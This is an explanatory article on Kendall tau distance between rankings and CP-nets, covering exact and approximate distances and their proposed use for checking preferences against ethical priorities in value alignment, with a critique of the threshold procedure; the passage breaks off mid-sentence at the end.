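# Kendall tau distance as a measure of value alignment between rankings

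## What does Kendall tau distance count?

Kendall tau distance measures how much two rankings of the same options disagree by counting the pairs of options they put in opposite order. If an agent's preferences and a moral code each rank the agent's possible actions, the distance measures how much the two rankings differ. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, proposed using the distance this way to detect preferences that stray from ethical principles or other outside priorities.

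### Counting pairs

Suppose a driver ranks four routes to work from fastest to slowest: school street, bypass, high street, lane. A road-safety officer ranks the same routes from least to most dangerous for pedestrians: bypass, lane, high street, school street. Both rankings are total orders, meaning they compare every pair of routes and contain no ties. Four routes make six pairs.

| Pair | Driver puts first | Officer puts first | Order |
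|---|---|---|---|
| School street, bypass | School street | Bypass | Opposite |
| School street, high street | School street | High street | Opposite |
| School street, lane | School street | Lane | Opposite |
| Bypass, high street | Bypass | Bypass | Same |
| Bypass, lane | Bypass | Bypass | Same |
| High street, lane | High street | Lane | Opposite |

Four of the pairs are discordant, meaning that the two rankings put them in opposite order, so the distance is 4.

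*Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) defines the general Kendall tau distance as a sum over every pair of distinct options. A pair counts as 0 if both rankings order it alike and 1 if they order it oppositely. For n options, the sum is 0 when the rankings are identical and n(n−1)/2, the total number of pairs, when one is the reverse of the other.

A raw count means little until one knows how many pairs there were. Four discordant pairs are most of what four options allow, but with twenty options there are 190 pairs and four of them are about 2%. Hence the normalised form:

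normalised distance = discordant pairs ÷ (n(n−1)/2)

It runs from 0 to 1, and for the driver and the officer it is 4/6, or about 0.67.

The name comes from the statistician Maurice Kendall. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed a coefficient, tau, for the relationship between two rankings of the same objects. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Since every pair falls on one side or the other, the coefficient and the normalised distance carry the same information:

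tau = 1 − 2 × normalised distance

For the two rankings of routes, tau is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3, and 1 − 2 × 2/3 gives −1/3 as well.

A normalised distance of 0.5 corresponds to a tau correlation of zero, which is the average for unrelated rankings, so it shows no agreement beyond chance. Piek and Petrov (2024), in *On a weighted generalization of Kendall's tau distance*, prove that reversing one of two rankings changes their normalised distance from d to 1 − d. If every possible ranking is paired with its reverse, the two distances from the officer's ranking in each pair add up to 1, so the average over all possible rankings is exactly 0.5. A random ordering of the four routes would, on average, be closer to the officer's ranking than the ordering given by the driver in the table.

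The same number is also the fewest swaps of neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. In the driver's list, the school street has to drop past the bypass, the high street and the lane, which takes three swaps, and then the lane has to move ahead of the high street, which takes one more. That makes four swaps for four discordant pairs. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of only that pair, so each swap removes at most one discordant pair, and there must be at least as many swaps as discordant pairs. No more are needed, because as long as the two lists differ, the first has at least one pair of neighbours that the second puts in the opposite order, and swapping them removes one discordant pair. Bubble sort, a simple sorting method, uses the same swaps, so some authors call the distance "bubble sort distance".

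### What makes the count a metric

Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a function d that meets four conditions, whatever P, Q and R one picks:

1. d(P,Q) is never negative.
2. d(P,Q) = d(Q,P).
3. d(P,Q) = 0 exactly when P and Q are the same.
4. d(P,R) ≤ d(P,Q) + d(Q,R), the triangle inequality.

The fourth condition, the triangle inequality, is the most useful for measuring alignment because it limits how far apart two rankings can be when their distances to a third are known. If an agent's ranking is 3 discordant pairs from a code of conduct, and the code is 2 from the law, then the agent's ranking is at most 5 from the law.

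On total orders, the first three conditions are easy to see. For the fourth, Piek and Petrov look at one pair of options at a time. If P and R disagree about a pair, Q must agree with one of them and disagree with the other, so the pair adds 1 to the distance from P to R and 1 to the sum of the distances from P to Q and from Q to R. If P and R agree about the pair, it adds nothing to the distance from P to R and either 0 or 2 to the sum. The distance from P to R is therefore never greater than the sum.

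Each discordant pair adds 1 to the distance, wherever it appears in the list. If one driver swaps only the top two routes and another swaps only the bottom two, each driver's new ranking is at distance 1 from their original. Piek and Petrov study a version in which each pair has its own weight, and show that it is a metric if and only if all the weights are positive. If a pair has weight zero, two different rankings can be at distance zero.

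### Rankings with gaps

So far, both rankings have ordered every pair of items, but people often leave some pairs unordered. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) distinguishes two reasons for this. A voter may regard two candidates as equal, which is a tie, or as incomparable, like apples and oranges. Ties are transitive, meaning that if x ties with y and y ties with z, then x ties with z, but incomparability need not be. A ranking that allows incomparable pairs is called a partial order.

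Suppose the officer still puts the bypass first and the school street last, but declines to rank the lane against the high street. Three pairs remain discordant. On the fourth, the driver has a preference and the officer has none, and it is not obvious whether that counts as disagreement.

In 2003, Fagin and colleagues compared the top results of different search engines. Two pages may both appear in one engine's top ten and both be missing from the other's, so the second engine's order for them is unknown. They gave each such pair a penalty p between 0 and 1. They called p = 0 optimistic, since it assumes no disagreement without evidence of one, and p = 1/2 neutral. In 2006, Fagin and four co-authors extended the penalty to rankings with ties. *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings* (Bansal and Fernández-Baca, 2008) gives the resulting distance as the number of discordant pairs plus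 p times the number of pairs that one ranking ties and the other orders.

Loreggia and colleagues took the last step, to partial orders in general. In their definition a pair of options adds

- 0 if both rankings order it the same way, or if both leave it uncompared;
- 1 if they order it oppositely;
- p, with 0.5 ≤ p < 1, if one ranking orders it and the other does not.

With p = 0.5 the driver and the less decided officer are 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 apart.

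Brandenburg and colleagues instead consider every total order compatible with a partial order. The officer's partial order has two, one with the lane ahead of the high street and one with it behind, and these lie 4 and 3 from the driver's ranking. One can then use the distance to the nearest or the farthest of these. The nearest-neighbour distance is not a metric, because it can be zero for two different orders and it violates the triangle inequality. The Hausdorff distance, which uses the farthest case, is a metric, but it assumes the most disagreement on every unranked pair. A penalty of one half gives 3.5 here, midway between the two, and takes only one pass over the pairs once both orders are written out.

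p has a lower limit because smaller values would violate the triangle inequality. Suppose there are only two options, i and j. P ranks i above j, Q leaves them uncompared, and R ranks j above i. Then d(P,R) = 1, while the distance through Q is p + p = 2p. The triangle inequality requires 1 ≤ 2p, so p must be at least 0.5. If p were 0.3, the direct distance would be 1 but the distance through Q only 0.6, so an agent could get closer to a moral code it contradicts by going through a ranking that leaves the options uncompared. *Comparing and Aggregating Partially Resolved Trees* (2009) uses the same counterexample to rule out small penalties in a distance between trees.

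A ranking can put i first, put j first, or leave the pair open. Moving between the first two positions adds 1 to the distance, and moving from either of them to the third adds p. When p is at least 0.5, going through another position is never shorter than moving directly, so the triangle inequality holds for each pair and therefore for the whole distance, which is the sum over pairs. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (Cicirello, 2019) reports the 2006 paper's general result for rankings with ties: the measure is a metric for p from 0.5 to 1, a "near metric" for smaller positive values, and not a proper distance at p = 0. It fails at p = 0 because an agent that left every pair open would be at distance zero from every moral code.

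Loreggia and colleagues also exclude p = 1, at which a missing comparison would cost as much as an outright reversal.

When rankings have ties, Kendall tau distance still counts pairs, but it no longer counts the swaps of neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. Cicirello gives an example with seven items in which eight pairs are discordant and ten more are tied in only one ranking, so the distance is 8 + 10p. Six swaps of neighbours are enough to turn one list of ranks into the other, or four if a swap exchanges items between adjacent groups of tied items.

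### CP-nets, and a driver with three wishes

Most people could not rank every option open to them, but they can usually state preferences about one aspect at a time. A CP-net (conditional preference network) stores such statements. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) explain how it works in *CP-nets*.

Each feature has a few possible values, and an outcome has one value for every feature. For each feature, the person first names its parent features, the ones whose values can change which values they prefer for that feature. Then, for each combination of the parents' values, the person ranks the feature's values. Every such statement assumes all else is equal. "I prefer a round table to a square one" means that the person prefers a round table to a square one that is alike in all other respects, not that they prefer any round table to any square one.

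Take a driver again, this time with three yes/no features:

- A: the driver arrives fast.
- B: the car rides smoothly.
- C: the car avoids the animal on the road.

The driver prefers yes to no on each of the three features, whatever the values of the other two, so no feature has a parent and the CP-net is separable. A capital letter means yes and a small letter means no. ABC is the fast, smooth trip that spares the animal, and ABc is the same trip except that the car hits the animal.

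The three statements produce an order over all the outcomes through worsening flips. A worsening flip changes one feature to a less preferred value and leaves the others unchanged. Changing ABC to ABc is a worsening flip, and so is changing ABc to Abc, which makes the ride rough as well. One outcome ranks above another exactly when a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second, so ABC ranks above Abc even though no single statement compares them.

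Three yes/no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, and 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs. Count the ordered ones from the top:

- ABC ranks above all 7 others.
- ABc, AbC and aBC each rank above 3 outcomes: the two that drop one more wish, and abc. That makes 9.
- Abc, aBc and abC each rank above abc, which makes 3.

The total is 19. In each of the other 9 pairs, which stay uncompared, one outcome is better on some feature and the other is better on another. For example, the driver arrives fast and hits the animal in ABc, but arrives late and spares it in aBC. No chain of worsening flips connects the two in either direction. Boutilier and colleagues point out that "all else equal" statements are weak in this respect, and that "they do not imply a stance on specific value tradeoffs".

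Unlike ties, incomparability is not transitive. Abc and aBc are one of the nine uncompared pairs, and aBc and AbC are another, but AbC ranks above Abc.

Dependencies between features order some pairs that would otherwise be left uncompared. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish but red with the vegetables, so soup is the parent of wine. The worsening flips form a single chain from fish with white, to fish with red, to vegetable with red, to vegetable with white, which orders all six pairs. If the diner wanted white wine with either soup, fish with red and vegetable with white would be left uncompared. The dependency also makes soup matter more than wine, since the wrong wine with the right soup is better than the right wine with the wrong soup, although the diner never stated that. Loreggia and colleagues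 show that separable nets leave the most pairs uncompared, because each real dependency removes at least one such pair. If the dependencies do not form a cycle, the result is always a partial order with a single best option.

The normalised distance needs a different divisor when so many pairs are uncompared. If someone wants the opposite of what the driver wants on all three features, the 19 ordered pairs are all reversed, and the 9 uncompared pairs are uncompared in both orders and add nothing. Dividing by all 28 pairs would give these complete opposites a distance of only 0.68. Loreggia and colleagues therefore divide by the number of pairs that at least one of the two orders compares, here 19, which gives a distance of 1. *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up on estimating the distance with a neural network, repeats the definition but gives the number of outcomes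 as the divisor. That is probably a slip, because dividing by the 8 outcomes here would give a distance of more than 2.

CP-nets are attractive because the driver has to write down so little. With m yes/no features there are 2^m outcomes, so ten unconditional statements specify an order over 1,024 outcomes, which form 523,776 pairs. But the share of pairs that such a net orders falls as features are added. In a pair that the net orders, each feature is yes in both outcomes, no in both, or yes only in the better one. That makes 3^m combinations, minus the 2^m in which the two outcomes are identical. With three features, the net orders 27 − 8 = 19 pairs, as before, or 68% of all pairs. With ten, it orders 58,025, or about 11%.

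## How is the distance between two CP-nets computed?

The direct way is to write out both orders in full and go through the pairs. Take the driver who wants to arrive fast (A), ride smoothly (B) and avoid the animal (C), and a second driver who agrees about B and C but would rather arrive late. Both CP-nets are separable. The 28 pairs of outcomes fall into four groups:

- 10 pairs have the same order for both drivers. The two outcomes agree on A, and one of them is at least as good on both B and C.
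- 4 pairs are discordant, because the two outcomes differ only on A.
- 10 pairs have an order for one driver only. The first driver ranks ABC above aBc, for example, but for the second driver ABC is worse on arrival time and better on the animal, so the pair stays open.
- 4 pairs are open for both drivers.

With the penalty p at 0.5, the distance is 4 + 10 × 0.5 = 9. Dividing by the 24 pairs that at least one driver orders gives a normalised distance of 9/24 = 0.375. Reversing B or C instead of A gives the same result, because features have the same role in a separable net.

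### The cost of an exact answer

Three features give 28 pairs of outcomes, nine give 130,816, and twenty give about 550 billion. Each pair also needs a dominance test, which checks whether a chain of worsening flips connects the two outcomes. The test is trivial in a separable net, because one outcome must be at least as good as the other on every feature. Dependencies complicate it because a chain may change a feature and later change it back. For example, the diner's chain from fish soup with white wine down to vegetable soup with white wine passes through red wine.

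The distance between two separable nets can be computed without listing outcomes. If the nets have m features and disagree on k of them, then 2^(m−k) × (3^k − 2^k) pairs are discordant and 2^k × (3^(m−k) − 2^(m−k)) pairs have the same order in both. Each net orders 3^m − 2^m pairs in total, so the remaining counts follow by subtraction. The computational difficulty therefore comes from nets with dependencies between features.

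The difficulty of computing the distance for those nets remains unsettled. Loreggia and colleagues conjecture that computing it exactly is intractable, and they prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can decide whether the distance between two CP-nets is zero. (A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.) Their proof relies on a result, which they attribute to Santhanam, Basu and Honavar's *Verifying Preferential Equivalence and Subsumption via Model Checking* (2013), that it is hard to decide whether two sets of "all else equal" statements induce the same order.

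That result concerns CP-nets in general, but Loreggia and colleagues define their distance only for nets that are acyclic and minimal, meaning that the dependencies form no cycle and every listed dependency makes a real difference. For such nets with yes/no features, it is easy to test whether the distance is zero. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) proves that each order an acyclic net can induce has exactly one minimal acyclic net. Two minimal nets are therefore at distance zero exactly when their tables are identical, which can be checked row by row. So the proposition does not cover the nets for which Loreggia and colleagues need it.

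Being able to check whether the distance is zero does not make the distance itself easy to compute. Goldsmith, Lang, Truszczyński and Wilson show that dominance tests are PSPACE-complete when the net may contain cycles, and PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder than those in NP. For acyclic nets, *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) reports that the test is NP-complete even with yes/no features and at most one directed path between any two of them. However, Koriche and Zanuttini note that the test takes only quadratic time if the net is acyclic and each feature has at most one parent. A hard dominance test also doesn't prove that the total count is hard to compute, because it might be possible to find the count without settling every pair, as it is for separable nets. Intractability for minimal acyclic nets is therefore still only a reasonable guess, although the same four authors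 call the metric NP-hard in a 2019 follow-up.

### O-CPD: make both orders total first

Loreggia and colleagues offer two approximations that can be computed from the tables alone. O-CPD (O-legal CP-net distance) fills the gaps in both partial orders and then counts discordant pairs. It requires the two nets to be O-legal, meaning that the features can be put in an order O where, in both nets, each feature depends only on earlier ones. No such order exists if one diner picks the wine to suit the soup and another picks the soup to suit the wine.

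To fill the gaps, sort the outcomes by the first feature in O, with the preferred value on top, then sort each half by the second feature, and so on, each time using the table row that fits the values already set. With O = A, B, C, the first driver's outcomes come out as

ABC, ABc, AbC, Abc, aBC, aBc, abC, abc.

Every pair that the CP-net orders keeps its order, and the position of the features determines the order of the other pairs. Abc (a fast, rough trip that hits the animal) now ranks above aBC (a late, smooth trip that spares it), although the driver never stated that preference.

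Two of these lists can be compared without writing them out. In a list sorted this way, the first feature on which two outcomes differ determines their order, so each table row determines the order of a fixed number of pairs. The calculation has three steps.

1. Equalise the parents. Each feature gets every parent it has in either net, and rows are copied where a net did not need the extra parent. This leaves both orders unchanged and makes the tables comparable row by row.
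2. For each row that differs, count the pairs it controls. If the net has m features, f of them come after X in O, and X has q parents, a row for X controls 2^(f + m − 1 − q) pairs.
3. Add up these counts and divide by the number of all pairs, 2^(m−1) × (2^m − 1).

The exponent in step 2 comes from the blocks in the list. Each value of X has a block of 2^f outcomes, so swapping the two blocks makes 2^f × 2^f pairs discordant. Of the m − 1 − f features before X, the row fixes the q parents and leaves the others free, so the swap happens in 2^(m − 1 − f − q) places. Multiplying the number of pairs per swap by the number of places gives the formula.

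Suppose a third driver has the first driver's preferences on A and C, but prefers a smooth ride on fast trips and a bumpy one on slow trips. B now has A as a parent, so the first driver's single row for B becomes two identical rows, one for fast trips and one for slow trips. Only the slow row differs from the third driver's. That row controls 2^(1 + 2 − 1) = 4 pairs, so O-CPD is 4/28, or 0.143. The exact distance is 4.5/23, or 0.196.

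O-CPD is a metric on O-legal nets, and it reaches 1 for completely opposite preferences. It agrees with the exact distance whenever both nets induce total orders. All its errors come from pairs of outcomes that are incomparable in at least one net. Such a pair adds 0 or p to the exact distance but may add 0 or 1 to O-CPD. The two measures also divide by different totals. Loreggia and colleagues bound the error by the largest possible number of incomparable pairs, and describe the bound as very loose. With ten separable features, about 89% of the pairs are incomparable, so the bound rules out very little.

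### I-CPD: no shared ordering needed

I-CPD, or induced CP-net distance, also equalises the parents and looks for rows that differ, but it has no ordering O. A differing row for X counts as 2^(m − 1 − q + s), where s is the number of features that depend directly on X. The factor 2^(m − 1 − q) is the number of pairs that differ only on X and to which the row applies. Each dependent feature doubles this count, to allow for pairs that also differ on that feature and change order as a result. I-CPD then divides the sum over all differing rows by its largest possible value.

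The printed formula for that largest value has one term per feature, although a feature with parents has several rows. Under this formula, two opposite nets with dependencies would be more than 1 apart, so the sum should presumably run over rows. In separable nets each feature has only one row, so summing over features or rows gives the same result, and I-CPD is the share of features on which the nets disagree.

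These are the values when a second driver reverses one of the first driver's three wishes:

| Wish reversed | Exact distance (p = 0.5) | O-CPD, with O = A, B, C | I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, arrive fast | 9/24 = 0.375 | 16/28 = 0.571 | 4/12 = 0.333 |
| B, ride smoothly | 9/24 = 0.375 | 8/28 = 0.286 | 4/12 = 0.333 |
| C, avoid the animal | 9/24 = 0.375 | 4/28 = 0.143 | 4/12 = 0.333 |

O-CPD weights each feature by its place in O. In a separable net any ordering of the features is allowed, so whoever runs the calculation chooses the weights, perhaps without noticing. With O = C, B, A, a driver who would rather hit the animal is at 0.571 from the first driver instead of 0.143, though neither driver's preferences have changed. (Whether some features ought to weigh more is a moral question, for a later section.)

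The exact distance, I-CPD and O-CPD can differ more when there are more features. If two drivers with ten separable wishes disagree on one, the exact distance is about 0.255 and I-CPD is 0.1. O-CPD is 0.5 if the disputed wish comes first in O and 0.001 if it comes last.

### How the approximations did in tests

Loreggia and colleagues tested both measures on random CP-nets with two to nine yes/no features, using 1,000 nets of each size and p = 0.5. At nine features, computing the exact distance took about 32,929 milliseconds per pair of nets, while either approximation took 27. For the smallest nets, the exact computation was faster because equalising the parents for the approximations takes time.

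Accuracy was tested by drawing three nets at a time and judging which of two was closer to the third. On O-legal nets, O-CPD gave a different answer from the exact distance in about 9% of cases and I-CPD in about 13%, and these rates changed little as the nets grew. Two simple baselines, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance computed on a list of matching and non-matching rows, were less accurate. I-CPD was also more accurate than the baselines on nets that were not O-legal, where O-CPD does not apply.

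The paper's introduction goes further and places the approximation "never more than 10% away from the true distance". The table above already contains larger errors: O-CPD is 52% too high for A and 62% too low for C. The 10% refers to an average, and to one that can hide a good deal. The "mean percentage error", as printed, is the average of

100 × (exact distance − approximation) ÷ exact distance

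with the sign left in, so overestimates cancel underestimates. On the three reversals, O-CPD's signed errors average 11%, but their average size is 46%. I-CPD also averages 11%, and in its case that is the error every time. The figure of about 7% that the authors report for I-CPD on nets that are not O-legal is a signed average too. The 9% and 13% are safer guides, since wrong answers cannot cancel.

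All of these results depend on how the random CP-nets were generated. Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues built the generator, described in *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets* (2017), because real data on people's CP-nets did not exist and earlier methods of producing random ones were biased. It makes every possible net of a given size equally likely, subject to a limit on the number of parents each feature can have. But nets with many dependencies vastly outnumber simple ones. For five yes/no features, Allen and colleagues count 32 nets for one arrangement in a chain and about 1.03 million for an arrangement in which one feature depends on the other four.

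Separable nets rarely occur in such a sample. Three yes/no features allow 488 nets, of which 8 are separable, and four allow 481,776, of which 16 are. A random thousand with four features will most likely contain none. Separable nets leave the most pairs open, and the approximations go wrong on open pairs. They may also be closer to what people would write down. In *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025) concentrate on nets with at most one parent per feature, reasoning that most people's preferences do not depend on many attributes at once. For drivers like the ones above, the error rates could well be higher than 9% and 13%.

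### Learning the distance with a neural network

Loreggia and colleagues then trained a neural network, CPMetric, to estimate the exact distance from the two CP-nets without constructing their orders. The network takes each CP-net as two matrices. One shows which features depend on which. The other has a row for each feature and a column for each combination of values of the remaining features, and its entries give the preferred values. An encoder compresses each CP-net, and further layers use the two compressed versions to estimate the distance, either as a single number or as one of ten intervals between 0 and 1. In some versions, they first trained the encoders as autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input from a compressed form.

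For each size from three to seven features they generated 1,000 random nets (three features allow only 488 different ones), trained on pairs from 900 of them and tested on pairs from the other 100, repeating this with ten different splits. These are the average absolute errors when the network had to give a number:

| Features | CPMetric, across three versions | I-CPD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.042–0.047 | 0.058 |
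| 4 | 0.024–0.025 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.026–0.027 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 0.025–0.026 | 0.037 |

CPMetric more than halved the error at four features but cut it by only about a third at seven. When the task was to pick the right interval out of ten, one version of CPMetric did slightly worse than I-CPD at seven features, and the other two did barely better.

The test pairs were also easier than they might have been, because two nets drawn at random are usually a middling distance apart and very small distances are rare. Evening out the data raised the average error on the interval task from 0.27 to 0.63 intervals with three features and from 0.25 to 0.50 with four. Someone checking whether an agent is close to a set of ethical priorities needs good estimates of small distances, for which the network had the fewest examples.

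In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* (2019), Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues tested how well CPMetric determines whether a course of action is closer to the user's preferences or to the ethical constraints, the comparison they consider necessary for alignment. On 1,000 random triples for each size, CPMetric chose correctly in 85% to 92% of cases and I-CPD in 90% to 93%. I-CPD was more accurate at every size.

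The measure with the larger errors makes the better comparisons. The authors conjecture that the direction of the errors matters. Suppose two nets lie at exact distances of 0.40 and 0.42 from a third. A method that is always 0.04 too low gives 0.36 and 0.38, so it still identifies the closer net. A method that is off by only 0.02, but too high on the first and too low on the second, gives 0.42 and 0.40 and picks the wrong net.

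CPMetric's advantage is speed. At seven features it needed 0.14 milliseconds per triple, while I-CPD needed 4.65. Training, however, requires exact distances for many pairs of nets, which is the calculation the network is meant to avoid. The matrix of preferences also doubles in width with every added feature, and at twenty features it would have over ten million entries. The CPMetric paper suggests reusing encoders trained on small nets for larger ones, but leaves this to future work. For a one-off check of two nets with a handful of features, the exact count is feasible, so there is little reason to approximate.

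### Measures that count only single changes

Later authors have mostly counted swaps instead of using Kendall tau distance. A swap here is a pair of outcomes that differ on exactly one feature. With m yes/no features there are m × 2^(m−1) swaps, or 12 in the driver's case. A single table row determines the order of each swap, so a complete net orders them all, and neither dominance tests nor a penalty p is needed.

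*Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (Alkhiri and Mouhoub, 2022) measures similarity as the share of swaps that two nets order the same way, for nets in which some combinations of values are impossible. Both nets must have the same dependencies and constraints. In the paper's worked example, two diners disagree on 2 of 12 swaps, and the reported similarity is 0.167. That is the share on which the diners disagree, and by the paper's definition the similarity should be 10/12, or 0.833. The paper also proposes comparing only the best feasible outcomes, by counting the features on which they differ, but finding the best outcome under constraints is itself NP-hard.

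Ali and colleagues count the swaps on which two nets disagree, and use the count to merge several people's CP-nets into one. The best merged net can be exponentially large. A simpler method takes each feature's table from whichever person's net has the least total disagreement with the others. They prove that if no feature has more than one parent, the resulting net has at most 4/3 of the smallest possible disagreement.

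For separable nets, the share of swaps on which two nets disagree equals I-CPD, so each of the three drivers' reversals scores 4/12. With dependencies, the share of swaps doesn't capture everything Kendall tau distance measures. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish and red with the vegetables. A second diner who reverses the soup preference disagrees with the first on 2 of the 4 swaps, and so does a third who reverses both wine preferences. But all three diners have total orders, so the exact distances from the first diner can be computed, and they are 4/6 for the soup reversal and 2/6 for the wine reversal.

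## How is the distance used to check decisions against ethical priorities?

Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable use the distance to decide when an agent may follow its user's preferences. If the user's ordering is close enough to the ethical priorities, the agent follows it. If not, the agent works down the user's ordering until it reaches an ethically acceptable option. This method assumes that ethical priorities and preferences are the same kind of object, which Rossi had argued before there was a distance for comparing them.

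### Ethics as a second ordering

In *Moral Preferences*, a 2016 workshop paper, Rossi described an ethical theory as a function from a context to a partial order over actions. Theories based on duties and on consequences may order the actions differently, but each gives an order, as do a person's preferences. At that stage, Rossi suggested merging two CP-nets, one moral and one personal. The moral order would take priority, and the preferences would decide only where they were consistent with it.

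Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) asked in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* whether ethical principles could enter a group decision as the preferences of an extra "dummy" agent. They left the question open and instead proposed hard constraints for basic ethical laws. A hard constraint against killing prevents the group from choosing any option in which someone dies, however many members prefer it.

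In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) then compared the available formalisms. Hard constraints suit an ethics that sorts actions into permissible and impermissible, and numerical costs suit utilitarianism. CP-nets suit theories that rank actions without numbers, and they allow the right action to depend on the context. However, CP-nets cannot represent some orderings, so a net may only approximate the true ethical ordering. For example, a code concerned only with the animal on the road does not rank arriving fast against arriving late, but a CP-net with complete tables must rank one above the other.

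The 2017 paper also proposed judging people's preferences by their distance from a reference "moral CP-net". Its authors knew of no adequate distance for this, because a small change in a CP-net's tables can reverse the order of many pairs of outcomes. The next year, they and Mattei published the Kendall tau distance between the induced orders to provide one.

### Two thresholds

The four authors presented their procedure in *Value Alignment via Tractable Preference Distance*, a chapter of the anthology *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018). Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, summarise it in roughly these steps:

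1. Write the user's preferences as one CP-net and the ethical priorities as another.
2. Compute the distance between them, using a fast approximation.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, t1, let the user's preferences decide.
4. If it is above t1, go down the user's ordering until a decision is a "satisfactory compromise", as judged by another threshold, t2.

Rossi and Mattei describe t2 only as a threshold on distances between decisions. According to *Lesson 5_Value_Alignment*, cartabinaria's student notes on a March 2021 lecture about Loreggia's work, the agent looks for a less preferred decision that is closer than t2 to the ethically optimal one. Neither source explains how to measure the distance between two single decisions. Kendall tau distance can't do it, because it compares orderings. In a short summary, *Preferences and Ethical Priorities* (2019), Rossi and Loreggia say instead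 that the decision should comply with the ethical principles and be "close enough" to what the individual prefers.

The 2019 paper by Loreggia and colleagues repeats an earlier example of a driver who wants to go as fast as possible and would run over certain small animals. We can follow the steps with the three features from before: arriving fast (A), riding smoothly (B) and avoiding the animal (C), with a small letter for "no". Suppose this driver prefers A, B and c, while the ethical priorities are a, B and C, because fast driving endangers others. The nets for the driver's preferences and the ethical priorities are both separable.

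The driver's preferences match the ethical priorities only on the smooth ride. Of the 28 pairs of outcomes, 10 are discordant, 10 are ordered in only one of the nets, 4 are ordered the same way in both, and 4 are unordered in both. With p = 0.5, the normalised distance is (10 + 5)/24 = 0.625. If t1 is 0.5, the driver's preferences fail the check and the agent has to look for a compromise.

The driver's favourite outcome is ABc, and the ethical optimum is aBC. To continue, one has to choose a measure for t2. Suppose it counts the features on which a decision differs from the ethical optimum, and that a compromise may differ on one at most. ABc differs on two, so the agent rejects it and moves down. Three outcomes are one worsening flip below it:

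- ABC, a fast and smooth trip that spares the animal, differs from the optimum on one feature.
- aBc, a late and smooth trip that hits the animal, also differs on one.
- Abc, a fast and rough trip that hits the animal, differs on all three.

Both ABC and aBc pass, and the driver's CP-net doesn't rank either above the other, so the result depends on which one the agent tries first. If it sorts the outcomes by A, then B, then C, as O-CPD does, ABC comes second in the list and the animal survives. If it sorts by C, then B, then A, aBc comes second. Few people would call that outcome a compromise, since the driver arrives late and still runs over the animal.

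A designer could prevent this by giving the animal more weight in the measure behind t2, or by ruling out every outcome in which it is hit, like Greene and colleagues' hard constraints. Either way, the designer has to make a moral judgement that the two CP-nets do not contain.

### What the first threshold lets through

The check against t1 covers the whole ordering, even though the agent is making only one decision. A milder driver might share the ethical preferences for a late arrival and a smooth ride but still prefer to hit the animal. This driver's distance is 0.375, which passes a t1 of 0.5. The agent then follows the driver's preferences without further checks, and the driver's favourite outcome, aBc, includes hitting the animal.

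The opposite mistake is nearly harmless. If someone's ordering is far from the ethical priorities but their favourite option is the ethical optimum, the search accepts that option at its first step. A cautious designer would therefore set t1 low. With t1 at zero, anyone who does not agree completely with the ethical priorities goes through the search, and still gets their favourite option whenever it is within t2. Apart from saving time, the purpose of a higher t1 is unclear, since it lets people whose preferences are mostly acceptable have their favourite option even when that option is not acceptable.

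The right value of t1 also depends on how many features there are. These are the exact distances, with p = 0.5, between two separable nets that disagree on one, two or three features:

| Features in dispute | Out of 3 | Out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.255 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.428 |

With three features, every t1 between 0.375 and 0.625 gives the same verdicts, and any lower value requires complete agreement. Adding features on which everyone agrees makes the check more lenient. With t1 at 0.3, for example, the check would stop a driver who disagrees on one feature out of three but allow one who disagrees on one out of ten, even if the disagreement is about the animal in both cases.

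The approximations can also change the verdict. With t1 at 0.3, the milder driver passes under O-CPD if the animal is last in the feature ordering and fails if it is first.

### Who chooses, and what it costs the user

Rossi and Mattei do not say who should set t1 and t2. They ask, but do not answer, who should choose the ethical principles, how a system could behave properly in cultures that disagree about what is ethical, and how its boundary could change as a community's ethics change.

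In their article's second example, a film recommender learns both its goal and its limits from data. A parent shows it which films a child may and may not watch, and it learns those limits alongside what the child enjoys. A parameter lets the system designer choose any balance between following only the limits and following only the rewards. Designers would presumably also set t1 and t2, but that is a guess.

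Rossi and Loreggia see an advantage in keeping the two CP-nets separate, since different parties can then supply them. In a later book chapter, *Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues take the ethical principles from the agent's community, while the user supplies the other net. Whoever sets the thresholds decides how far the user may depart from the community's principles, and that choice may matter as much as either net.

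The choice of an acceptable distance matters most when the priorities are legal. Loreggia and colleagues give the example of a hiring committee whose ranking of candidates should be checked against diversity guidelines and laws. A committee may reasonably have some latitude under a guideline, but it is hard to see what distance from a law would be acceptable.

The one-page conference version of the proposal, *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), states that ethical principles should override preferences when the two conflict, but the procedure allows conflict up to t1 and accepts a compromise above it. Principles fully override preferences only when both thresholds are so strict that the agent always ends up at the ethical optimum, and then the agent has no need to consult the user's CP-net.

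In a fuller abstract of the same paper, Loreggia (2018) reports an experiment in which decisions did "not significantly degrade" by the user's own preferences when they conformed to the ethical principles. The abstract does not give the thresholds, and the size of the loss depends on them. For the driver who wants speed, the cost by the feature count above would be:

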